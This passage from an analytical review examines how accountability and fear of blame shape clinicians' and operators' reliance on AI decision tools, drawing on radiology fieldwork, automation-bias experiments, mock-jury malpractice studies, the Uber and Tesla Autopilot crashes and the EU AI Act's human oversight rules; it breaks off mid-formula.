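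The other two are more persuasive. Radiologists have to keep showing that they are trustworthy in each new case, even after past success. And even when a tool is as good as a radiologist, its user must still be able to answer a colleague who asks about a decision.

A doctor who must answer for a decision does not necessarily have to explain how the tool reached its output. Doctors routinely justify treatment by citing blood tests, though few could describe the chemistry. They can do this because a laboratory has checked the test and everyone in the hospital accepts it as a reason to act. A well-tested AI tool could be used to justify treatment in the same way if the hospital had decided when staff may rely on it. The hospital would then supply part of the justification, and the doctor would only have to explain why this patient was a suitable case.

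The fieldwork is also old. Procter and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists were reading film and writing on paper, but argue that the need to justify decisions has not changed. They are surely right about that. However, how radiologists treated a poor prototype is weak evidence of how they would treat the much better software now used in screening.

### Three departments in one hospital

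Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists at a large American hospital who used AI tools to diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and determine bone age. In all three departments, the tool's result often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came with no reasoning, which immediately made radiologists less certain.

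Only the lung radiologists consistently took the AI's results into account in their final judgements. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute this to what they call "AI interrogation practices". When the tool's finding differed from her own, a lung radiologist worked out how the two were related and reconciled them before deciding. She might change her mind or keep her original view. Radiologists in the other two departments instead regularly ignored the tool or accepted its result without much reflection.

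Opacity alone cannot explain the difference, because all three departments faced it. Effort is a better explanation. Questioning the tool took a good deal of time, and only the lung radiologists, among overstretched clinicians, spent that time. It is unclear why they thought it worthwhile. The departments had different diagnoses to make, and some tools' outputs may be easier to check than others.

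The result makes sense if clinicians need to be able to explain their decisions. Lebovitz and colleagues write that opacity causes trouble when people must merge different claims into "a single decision that a human expert can stand behind". A radiologist who has gone back to the scan and seen what the tool found can describe it to a colleague. If she ignores the tool, she can still defend her own reading, though this may be harder if someone asks why she disregarded the software. A radiologist who accepts the tool's result without checking it is in the worst position, because she has nothing to support her conclusion.

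In a log of decisions, a clinician who questions a tool and then agrees with it would leave the same record as one who agrees without checking.

Galsgaard and Buch, who studied radiology staff at two Danish hospitals, also found that people learn when to trust, question or override a tool. They regard this as a new kind of expertise, which staff develop as they work out questions of trust and responsibility in their daily work. If they are right, a hospital that replaces a tool, or installs an update that changes its typical mistakes, may lose some of that expertise without noticing.

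### When staff have to justify doing without the tool

Accountability can also push clinicians towards a tool. Van Voorst's *No longer morally justifiable* describes a Scandinavian hospital where an AI system produced detailed radiographic drawings for cancer diagnosis and treatment faster and more accurately than a person could. Once staff had the system, making patients wait came to seem unethical, and clinicians had to justify delays that had previously been a normal part of the work.

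This pressure is welcome if the tool is as good as it seems. But the lung radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study needed time to question their tool, and clinicians lose that time when every delay looks like a moral failure. Hospital staff could end up using a tool willingly but no longer examining it.

### Trust and the condition of the patient

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta about whether they would trust AI recommendations for patients in different conditions. Most of the clinicians worked in intensive care or emergency departments.

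| Patient | Would trust the AI somewhat or strongly |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% |
| In the emergency department, not yet diagnosed | 44% |

The same clinicians answered about all four patients, and 18 fewer would trust the AI with an intensive-care patient than with a stable one, a drop from 75 to 44 per cent. The differences among the three lower figures were not significant. Strong distrust rose from 2 per cent for stable patients to 12 per cent for those in intensive care.

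Higher stakes alone do not justify demanding more of a tool when a patient is very ill. The precision at which an alarm becomes worth acting on depends on the harm of acting on a false alarm relative to the benefit of acting on a true one. For a very sick patient, the wrong treatment may do four times as much harm and the right one four times as much good, in which case the required precision stays the same. Clinicians have good reason to trust a tool less with sicker patients if it is less accurate for those patients, or if the harm from errors grows faster than the benefit of correct treatment. The survey was not about a specific tool, so its respondents had no accuracy figures to consider.

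Accountability could explain the pattern, since a death in intensive care draws more questions than an uneventful night on a ward. The survey did not cover accountability. In the 11 accompanying interviews, clinicians insisted on making the final decision and doing their own reasoning. "I only trust AI 50%," one nurse said, adding that she still worked through each situation herself.

Darla and colleagues took five of the interviewees through the case of a man with septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection. These clinicians were sceptical about AI help with simple decisions, such as the first fluids to give. They were more receptive to it for harder ones, such as which drug to use to raise his blood pressure, though often only if they could trust the data. Five people cannot establish much, but their preference is easy to understand. A clinician can justify a routine decision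 by saying that she followed the protocol, and AI adds nothing to that justification. She has more use for another source of reasons when the protocol doesn't cover the decision.

Some of the clinicians' stated preferences would help them justify decisions. All 57 clinicians said that transparency was important. When shown mock alerts about the choice of intravenous fluid, seven of the 11 interviewees preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the supporting study, and two more wanted a short message with a link to read later. A published trial works very well as a formal justification because a doctor can cite it to anyone.

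However, eight of the 11 favoured an alert that did not mention AI, and some said they were tired of the term. Removing the label might reduce irritation, but a clinician who does not know that a recommendation came from an AI system cannot truthfully explain its source or consider the mistakes such systems tend to make. The alerts in each pair also differed in more than one way, so the wording about AI may not have decided the choice.

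Darla and colleagues suggest that hospitals introduce AI for stable patients first, where trust is highest, and extend it gradually. This would give staff time to learn how a tool behaves while the risk is low. But the results would be weak evidence of its performance in the patients for whom staff trust it least, because a tool that works on a quiet ward may fail in intensive care. The survey is limited because its respondents were volunteers judging imagined situations, and 61 per cent had never used AI in clinical practice. Several of the researchers also work on the trial that supplied the mock alerts.

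### Worry about responsibility and worry about error

Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), in *Is accuracy enough?*, surveyed staff and patients of Norwegian clinics that test how well nerves, muscles and the brain are working. The 64 staff who replied were physicians, nurses and other technicians. From a list of possible concerns about AI decision support, they chose these:

| Concern | Staff who shared it |
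|---|---|
| Responsibility when something goes wrong | 70% |
| Dependence on AI and loss of diagnostic skill | 63% |
| Extra work, for example when clinician and AI disagree | 52% |
| Poorer relationships with patients | 38% |
| Full or partial replacement by AI | 36% |
| More diagnostic errors | 25% |

Almost three times as many staff worried about responsibility as about an increase in errors. Better test results would therefore address a concern that most of them did not have. Yet only 45 per cent of the staff expected the technology to make diagnoses more accurate, compared with 67 per cent of the 129 patients.

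A story in the questionnaire shows where the worry might come from. A nurse technician tests a patient for carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve in the wrist, using an AI system that is as accurate as a physician. Based on the result, she decides that the patient does not need to see a specialist. If the patient later turns out to have something worse, she will have to explain a decision that doctors used to make. Her training may not have prepared her to do that, and the system's accuracy does not help her explain it.

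Staff and patients agreed that healthcare personnel should keep responsibility for the final decision. But 65 per cent of patients worried that staff would rely too much on the AI, and 50 per cent worried that staff would not understand it well enough. When clinicians take responsibility for an output they cannot assess, patients have less protection than they may suppose.

These percentages are only a rough guide. Of the patients who received the questionnaire, 11 per cent completed it, and the response rate among staff is unknown. People also report more concerns when they choose from a list.

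In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals at eight institutions in three regions about the conditions under which they would trust AI. Their trust depended on local testing, transparency, the institution's endorsement and clear rules about who was accountable. They were willing to use AI for screening, flagging risks and finding information, but worried about confidently stated errors, especially in drug doses and interactions. Not all of them had used such a tool, because the study also accepted people who had only come across one in training or a pilot project.

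Of those four conditions, only transparency concerns explaining an output. Local testing and the institution's endorsement allow a doctor to cite a blood test without understanding its chemistry. Abu Assab and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals write policies on how staff should use, document, challenge and override AI outputs. *Beyond the algorithm*, which examines AI in radiology and cancer care, draws on sociological work with a similar implication. In its account, people's trust in an institution depends on their trust in its representatives, such as doctors, and the institution in turn lends those doctors legitimacy.

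However, clinicians can cite the hospital's approval to justify accepting any output, including a wrong one that they should have caught. A policy avoids this only if it also states which cases the approval does not cover.

### Is accountability an excuse for resisting change?

When clinicians cite accountability as a reason not to rely on an accurate tool, a manager who has paid for it may suspect that they simply dislike anything new. This suspicion should be tested because it affects how the hospital should respond. If clinicians lack a reason they can use to justify a decision, the hospital should supply one, but better explanations won't help if they are merely attached to old habits.

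Clinicians do not reject most tools in most situations, which they presumably would if they were resistant to change in general. Lung radiologists engaged with AI while colleagues in the same hospital did not. Clinicians took up TREWS, a sepsis tool, although they had to answer for their patients' treatment. The Norwegian staff were generally positive about AI in their field, and only two of Darla and colleagues' 57 respondents called it potentially disruptive.

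However, clinicians might resist selectively, welcoming help with stable patients but defending the difficult cases on which their status depends. Their answers would then look the same as if they were concerned about accountability. More than a third of the Norwegian staff worried about being replaced, so there was some self-interest. Clinicians may also find a tool inconvenient. Zając and colleagues, who did fieldwork at nine medical sites in Denmark and Kenya, start *Towards Clinically Useful AI* from the view that radiologists often leave AI unused because it does not address the problems they face. In those cases, neither accountability nor habit is needed to explain why they don't use it.

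The best evidence for the manager's suspicion comes from people who did not have to answer for their decisions. The volunteers in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments chose their own forecasts over a better model's, and Küper and colleagues' dermatologists rejected most of the correct advice they saw in a study where no patient could be harmed. If people reject good advice even when they will never have to explain themselves, accountability cannot be the whole reason that clinicians do so. None of the fieldwork and surveys described here varied how much clinicians had to justify their decisions, so they cannot show how much accountability contributes.

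A clinician can have a reason for a decision and still be wrong. Procter and colleagues set out to describe how radiologists made their decisions defensible, but a radiologist can give a fluent, professional explanation for dismissing a mark that is on a cancer. The professors of ear medicine who were often wrong when they rejected an AI recommendation could presumably have defended most of their choices.

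Still, some reasons are easier to check than others. A colleague can check "That is dust on the film" by looking at the image, but there is no similar check for "I prefer to rely on my own judgement", which would apply equally to every tool and every patient. A clinician who appeals to accountability should be able to say what she would need to defend following the tool, such as a local test, a similar case or a policy. If the hospital provides it and she still refuses, the manager's explanation becomes the more likely one.

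A hospital could test staff's reasons for overriding a tool by recording them and comparing them with the eventual diagnoses. If staff who cited an artefact were right 95 times in 100, and those who cited a general impression 40 times in 100, an artefact would remain a good reason to override the tool, but a general impression should no longer be enough on its own. The hospital would also have to ask for reasons when staff accept a recommendation. Otherwise, overriding the tool would take more work than agreeing with it, and busy staff might agree just to avoid writing a reason.

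## How does the prospect of blame change reliance?

An operator who expects to be questioned may check a tool's output more carefully, or she may choose the decision that will be easier to defend if it turns out badly. More checking usually improves decisions, but choosing the one that is easier to defend can make them worse, because it isn't always the one most likely to be right. Experiments have found some evidence of more careful checking, and mock-jury studies suggest which decisions are easier to defend.

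### Do people check more when they must answer for mistakes?

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias with simulated flying tasks. In one experiment, described in Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced when a gauge or a point on the map needed a response. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map never did.

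In six of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce that a response was needed. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Excessive trust doesn't explain these errors well, because students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent, when it was 94 per cent. Despite the errors, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it.

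Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that accountability could reduce automation bias. Students who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors, but being accountable for other aspects of the task did not help. People seem to put effort into whatever they expect to be asked about. A student who had to answer only for her speed, for example, would have a reason to follow the aid immediately without checking the gauges.

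*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit from accountability among 52 students in a simulated combat task. The students used an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of automation checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same association among students and commercial pilots.

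This association is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, so making a careless pilot feel accountable might not change how she flies. The researchers' demands may also have added little because pilots already expect to answer for their errors. Clinicians have much the same expectation, so another reporting requirement in a hospital may achieve less than the student experiments suggest.

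Checking also helps only if operators have something reliable to check against. The students could look at gauges that were never wrong, whereas the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment had only the image the AI had already assessed. Accountability should therefore reduce automation bias most where operators have good independent evidence that they would otherwise ignore.

### Answering for the result or for the reasoning

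People can be held accountable for how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they made it (process accountability). Suppose a radiologist dismisses an alarm about a possible brain bleed. Under outcome accountability, her department judges her by whether the patient had a bleed, and under process accountability, by whether she examined the marked area and had a good reason to dismiss the alarm.

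In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The effect is strongest when that audience also cares about accuracy and about how people decide. People who know their audience's views tend to move towards them. A clinician who reports to the manager who bought the tool may therefore learn to agree with the tool rather than examine it.

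Holding operators accountable for outcomes also means punishing them for bad luck. If an operator follows a tool only when its advice has a 90 per cent chance of being right, she will still be wrong in about 10 of every 100 cases. A manager who looks only at outcomes will question her about those ten, although she may have made the best decision each time. A clinician in this position could protect herself by ordering extra tests or passing difficult patients to colleagues, neither of which necessarily helps the patients.

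Process accountability avoids this problem but can encourage people to follow procedures superficially. A radiologist can record that she examined the marked area after only glancing at it, so her hospital would still have to compare recorded reasons with eventual diagnoses.

### Do jurors blame radiologists for disagreeing with AI?

Patients seldom sue over decisions that turned out well, so jurors mostly judge doctors after a bad outcome. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and whose patient then sued. When an AI system had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9 per cent sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7 per cent in the lung-cancer case.

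Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that only half of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist and the AI had both missed a brain bleed. Participants held radiologists more liable for contradicting a correct AI system than for making the same mistake without AI. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that people may blame radiologists because they think AI is more accurate than it is.

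Participants blamed the radiologist less when they had information about the AI's errors. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third if participants knew the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its negative results that are wrong. A low rate helps the radiologist because it suggests that a bleed the AI missed was unusually hard to see.

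It is partly reasonable for jurors to blame a radiologist more when the AI flagged a bleed she missed. The AI's finding is some evidence that the bleed was detectable, and it gave her a warning she would not otherwise have had. Jurors might also blame her for dismissing a colleague's correct warning, so the result doesn't by itself show that they favour machines.

But jurors only see the cases that went wrong. Suppose a radiologist examines and dismisses 50 alarms, of which 49 are false. Her judgement has been very good, but only the patient whose alarm was correct has grounds to sue. If 16 per cent of the tool's alarms are correct, as in the earlier worked example, jurors who don't know this will think she ignored a much stronger warning than she did. They need to know the alarms' precision to judge how reasonable it was to dismiss one.

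In a 2026 follow-up in *Nature Health*, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether the order of work also matters. According to a preprint of the study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about a patient with signs of a stroke. An AI system correctly flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

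In one version of the story, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and again with it. Of the participants given the single-reading version, 75 per cent (106 of 142) thought she had failed in her duty to the patient, compared with 53 per cent (74 of 140) of those given the two-reading version. The patient suffered the same harm in both, so participants were evidently judging how she worked as well as the result.

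AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. That explanation is odd, because the radiologist had overruled the AI. Participants more likely gave the radiologist who read the scan twice credit for forming her own opinion before seeing the AI's result, or for looking twice. The study cannot separate these explanations, because the same radiologist did both.

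A procedure can reduce blame without reducing errors. Bernstein and colleagues expect double reading to make radiologists less likely to fix on the AI's answer, although it may take longer. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, however, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction were more likely to accept it when it was wrong. A radiologist who has already decided that there is no bleed might also be reluctant to change her mind when the AI is right, which would cause the mistake in the story. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the study did not test cases in which the AI misses the bleed.

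### Does following AI advice protect a doctor?

Some legal scholars predicted that doctors who follow unusual AI recommendations would be more likely to lose a malpractice case, because the law favours standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction on a representative sample of American adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor used an AI system to help choose her chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg, or an unusual one, 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

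In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new samples in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts rather than juries.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
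|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Participants analysed | 1,356 | 1,202 | 1,358 | 248 |

(Higher ratings mean that the decision seemed more reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues print 60.07 for the German physicians' third rating, an obvious misprint for 6.07.)

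In the 2020 experiment, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended that dose. Agreeing with the AI therefore protected doctors more than giving standard care did, contrary to the legal scholars' prediction.

The 2023 American sample showed the same pattern, but agreement with the AI added only 0.42 points and the standard dose 0.29. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the first experiment may have overestimated the effect. German adults gave doctors hardly any credit for following the AI's advice to use the unusual dose.

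Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that accepting and rejecting unusual advice are about equally risky. The data support this well for the two groups of laypeople, but for the German physicians the data are also consistent with an advantage of up to 0.67 points for accepting unusual advice. That is nearly as large as the 0.72-point advantage for accepting advice to give the standard dose.

These ratings are also a limited guide to verdicts. Nearly all the averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to find the doctor's decision reasonable even when she had rejected the AI's advice. They did not hear opposing experts or discuss the case with other jurors. The experiments suggest that following AI advice usually provides some protection, but they do not show how often it would decide a case.

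Not all doctors expect that following an AI tool will protect them from blame. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried both about overriding a tool's warning and about following a tool that was wrong. One said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Bernstein and colleagues' results partly support this view, since half the participants blamed the radiologist even when the AI had made the same mistake.

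Operators may also worry about their reputation even when nobody is harmed. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to watch a technician perform an ultrasound scan for a blood clot and imagine being the patient. In some versions the technician made an error, which she corrected with help from an AI system or reference material. The error lowered participants' opinion of the technician even though the scan succeeded. Their trust in the AI barely changed, which is reasonable because its help was always correct.

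Participants considered the technician more expert when the AI monitored her automatically than when she asked it for help. An operator who has to request advice may therefore avoid doing so for fear of looking incompetent, however accurate the tool is. The students in Pal and colleagues' interviews avoided human teaching assistants for the same reason.

### How could blame distort a decision?

A simple illustration shows how blame could lead an operator to follow a tool that she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose she has a yes-or-no decision to make, so one of following and overriding the tool must be right. Let p be the chance that the tool is right in this case, given everything she knows. Let H be the harm from any error, F the additional cost to her of being blamed for wrongly following the tool, and O the additional cost of being blamed for wrongly overriding it. Then

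expected cost of following = (1 − p) × (H + F)

expected cost of overriding = p × (H + O).

Following costs her less when

p > (H + F) / (2H + F + O).

| Situation | H | F | O | She follows if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blame | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal blame for both errors | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Blame only for wrongly overriding | 10 | 0 | 10 | 33% |
| Blame only for wrongly following | 10 | 10 | 0 | 67% |
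| Blame only for wrongly overriding, ten times the harm | 100 | 0 | 10 | 48% |

(The values are invented.)

Suppose an operator is blamed only for wrongly overriding the tool, so she gives each of those errors a weight of 20 and each error from following the tool a weight of 10. She will then follow the tool whenever its chance of being right is above one third. In 100 cases where that chance is 40 per cent, following the tool would produce about 60 errors, with a total weight of 600, and overriding it would produce about 40, with a total weight of 800. She therefore protects herself by following the tool, and about 20 more patients come to harm than if she had overridden it.

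Equal blame does not change the threshold, although it might make her check more carefully. Blame also matters less if she gives great weight to the patient's welfare, as the last row of the table shows.

Bernstein and colleagues' brain-bleed results suggest that the imbalance is smaller than in this example. Half the participants blamed the radiologist when the AI had made the same mistake, and 73 per cent did when the AI had been right. If the harm from blame is proportional to those figures, even an operator who cared only about blame would follow advice that was more than about 41 per cent likely to be right (50 / (50 + 73)). She would therefore follow some advice that was probably wrong, but would reject advice that was very likely wrong.

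This estimate covers only missed bleeds, but a radiologist can also report a bleed that isn't there. If that leads only to an unnecessary second scan, the patient is unlikely to sue. The radiologist therefore has little to fear from wrongly following the tool's alarm and much more from wrongly dismissing it. When the tool raises no alarm, wrongly agreeing with it may lead to a lawsuit, while ordering an unnecessary scan probably will not.

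Fear of a lawsuit may therefore push radiologists towards reporting a possible bleed, whether or not the tool agrees with them. Ordering more scans can be right, because a missed bleed is usually much worse than an unnecessary scan, but fear of blame may lead doctors to order more than this difference in harm justifies.

The formula also suggests a risk in proposals to shield doctors from liability when they follow an approved tool. Such a shield would reduce F, and unless it also reduced O, doctors would have a stronger reason to follow advice they thought was wrong.

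The mock-jury studies measured how much people blamed doctors, not how doctors responded to the prospect of blame. Doctors may not know what jurors think, and many may put the patient first anyway. The studies therefore support the claim that doctors have an incentive to agree with AI, but they don't show that this incentive has changed how often doctors agree with it.

### The moral crumple zone and the Uber crash

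The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's use, blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology.

Many people have applied the idea to the first pedestrian death in a crash with an automated test car. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

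The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and did not correctly predict her path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before responding to an emergency, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The company relied on Vasquez to intervene, but she was looking at her phone for much of the journey and looked up only about a second before the crash.

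The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its drivers, but managers seldom checked the recordings.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

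The unequal legal consequences fit Elish's description, but Vasquez was partly to blame. She could have put down her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A better criticism is that the prosecution dealt only with her inattention, not the company's decisions that made inattention likely and dangerous.

The case also suggests why blame is a poor way to keep a safety driver attentive. Failures are rare, so an emergency is very unlikely during any one glance at a phone. A driver may know that she could go to prison after a fatal crash and still expect nothing to happen in the next few seconds. If managers had regularly reviewed the recordings, a form of process accountability, the driver in this case could have expected questions about her inattention long before the death that led to her prosecution.

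### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury took a broader view of responsibility in a case about a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a partial automation system. In April 2019, George McGee drove his Model S through a junction in Key Largo at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

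In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages, as well as compensation of $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for the estate of Benavides. In February 2026 the judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

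The verdict shows that jurors don't always put all the blame on the driver, even when he has plainly stopped watching the road. But it only partly contradicts Elish, because the jury still considered McGee mainly responsible. The two cases also differ in law, since prosecutors had to decide whether Uber had committed a crime, while the Florida jurors could divide responsibility for the crash between the driver and the company.

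Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the two sides disagree about why McGee relied on the car. The plaintiffs argue that Tesla misled him about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames McGee's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the crash.

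A driver who looks for his phone at 62 miles an hour is reckless even if he overestimates what his car can do. But if the company encouraged him to overestimate it, the company helped cause his over-reliance and can reasonably share the blame. Holding the company responsible gives it a reason to describe its system's limits accurately, which punishing the driver alone would not.

The size of the punitive award is a separate dispute. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company can deserve punishment for its own conduct even if someone else contributed more to the crash.

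The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or order a new trial. If it upholds Tesla's liability, they ask it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That would reduce the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). If the court cancelled only the punitive damages, Tesla would still owe about $43 million, and the jury's finding that it shared responsibility with a distracted driver would stand.

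## What does the law require of the person who makes the decision?

The European Union's AI Act sets out what a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do. Its oversight duties do not apply yet, and several depend on abilities that operators in experiments often lacked. In the United States and England, courts still decide who is responsible after someone has been harmed, largely under general law such as negligence. Doctors' organisations want legislators to change that.

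### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, including some used in medicine, hiring, education and credit scoring, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

Article 14 concerns how providers design these systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the provider must enable them to:

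- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

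Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* gives the same wording for the version in force since July 2026. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk.

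Neither article places a duty on an employed operator personally. A radiologist who accepts a wrong finding would not breach either article, though a patient might still sue her for negligence. Article 26 may help her, because it makes her employer responsible for giving her what she needs. A hospital that orders nurses to act on every alert from a high-risk system would probably breach Article 26, since those nurses have no authority to override an alert. The article does not mention time, which the lung radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study needed to question their tool.

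These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through the AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
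| Systems embedded in products that EU product-safety law regulates | 2 August 2028 |

AI software in a medical device would probably fall into the second group, so many clinicians may have to wait until 2028.

Article 26 also restricts how police use AI to identify someone from biometric data after the event, for example from recorded footage. They may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on that person based solely on the AI's output. The article does not define "solely". An officer who glanced at a match and approved it would have taken part in the decision but might have added nothing to it.

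### Can operators do what Article 14 presumes?

For each ability that Article 14 lists, at least one experiment has found people who lacked it:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What people did in an experiment |
|---|---|
| Notice unexpected performance | People reviewing an image system thought it was getting worse when its accuracy was constant |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Students who knew that an aid made mistakes still followed about four of its six wrong instructions |
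| Interpret the output correctly | Radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings |
| Disregard or override the output | Dermatologists who disagreed with an AI rejected its advice about as often when it was right as when it was wrong |
| Intervene in time | On a test track, 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle that their car failed to avoid |

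None of these people had the training that Article 26 will require, and some were doing tasks that the AI Act's oversight rules do not cover. Better training or design might have helped them. But the results are a reason to doubt that instructions and a stop button are enough for a person to oversee a system.

The requirement about automation bias is the weakest, because an operator who knows that people tend to follow tools too readily can still do so herself and may not be able to tell. She might also respond by distrusting everything the tool suggests. Article 14 does not mention under-reliance, although the doctors in several of the diagnostic trials rejected a lot of correct advice.

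Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for reducing automation bias as asymmetric. Article 14, which governs what providers supply, mentions the bias expressly, while Article 26, which covers deployers, refers only to competence, training and support in general. Yet a provider can only warn about the bias in its manual, while the deployer controls many of the likely causes, such as how many cases a radiologist must read in an hour.

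The power to override helps only if the operator uses it selectively. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. An overseer reverses half of its 100 errors, but also reverses 10 per cent of its correct decisions. She corrects 50 errors and creates 90, so the final number of correct decisions falls to 860. If e is the tool's error rate, she improves accuracy only when

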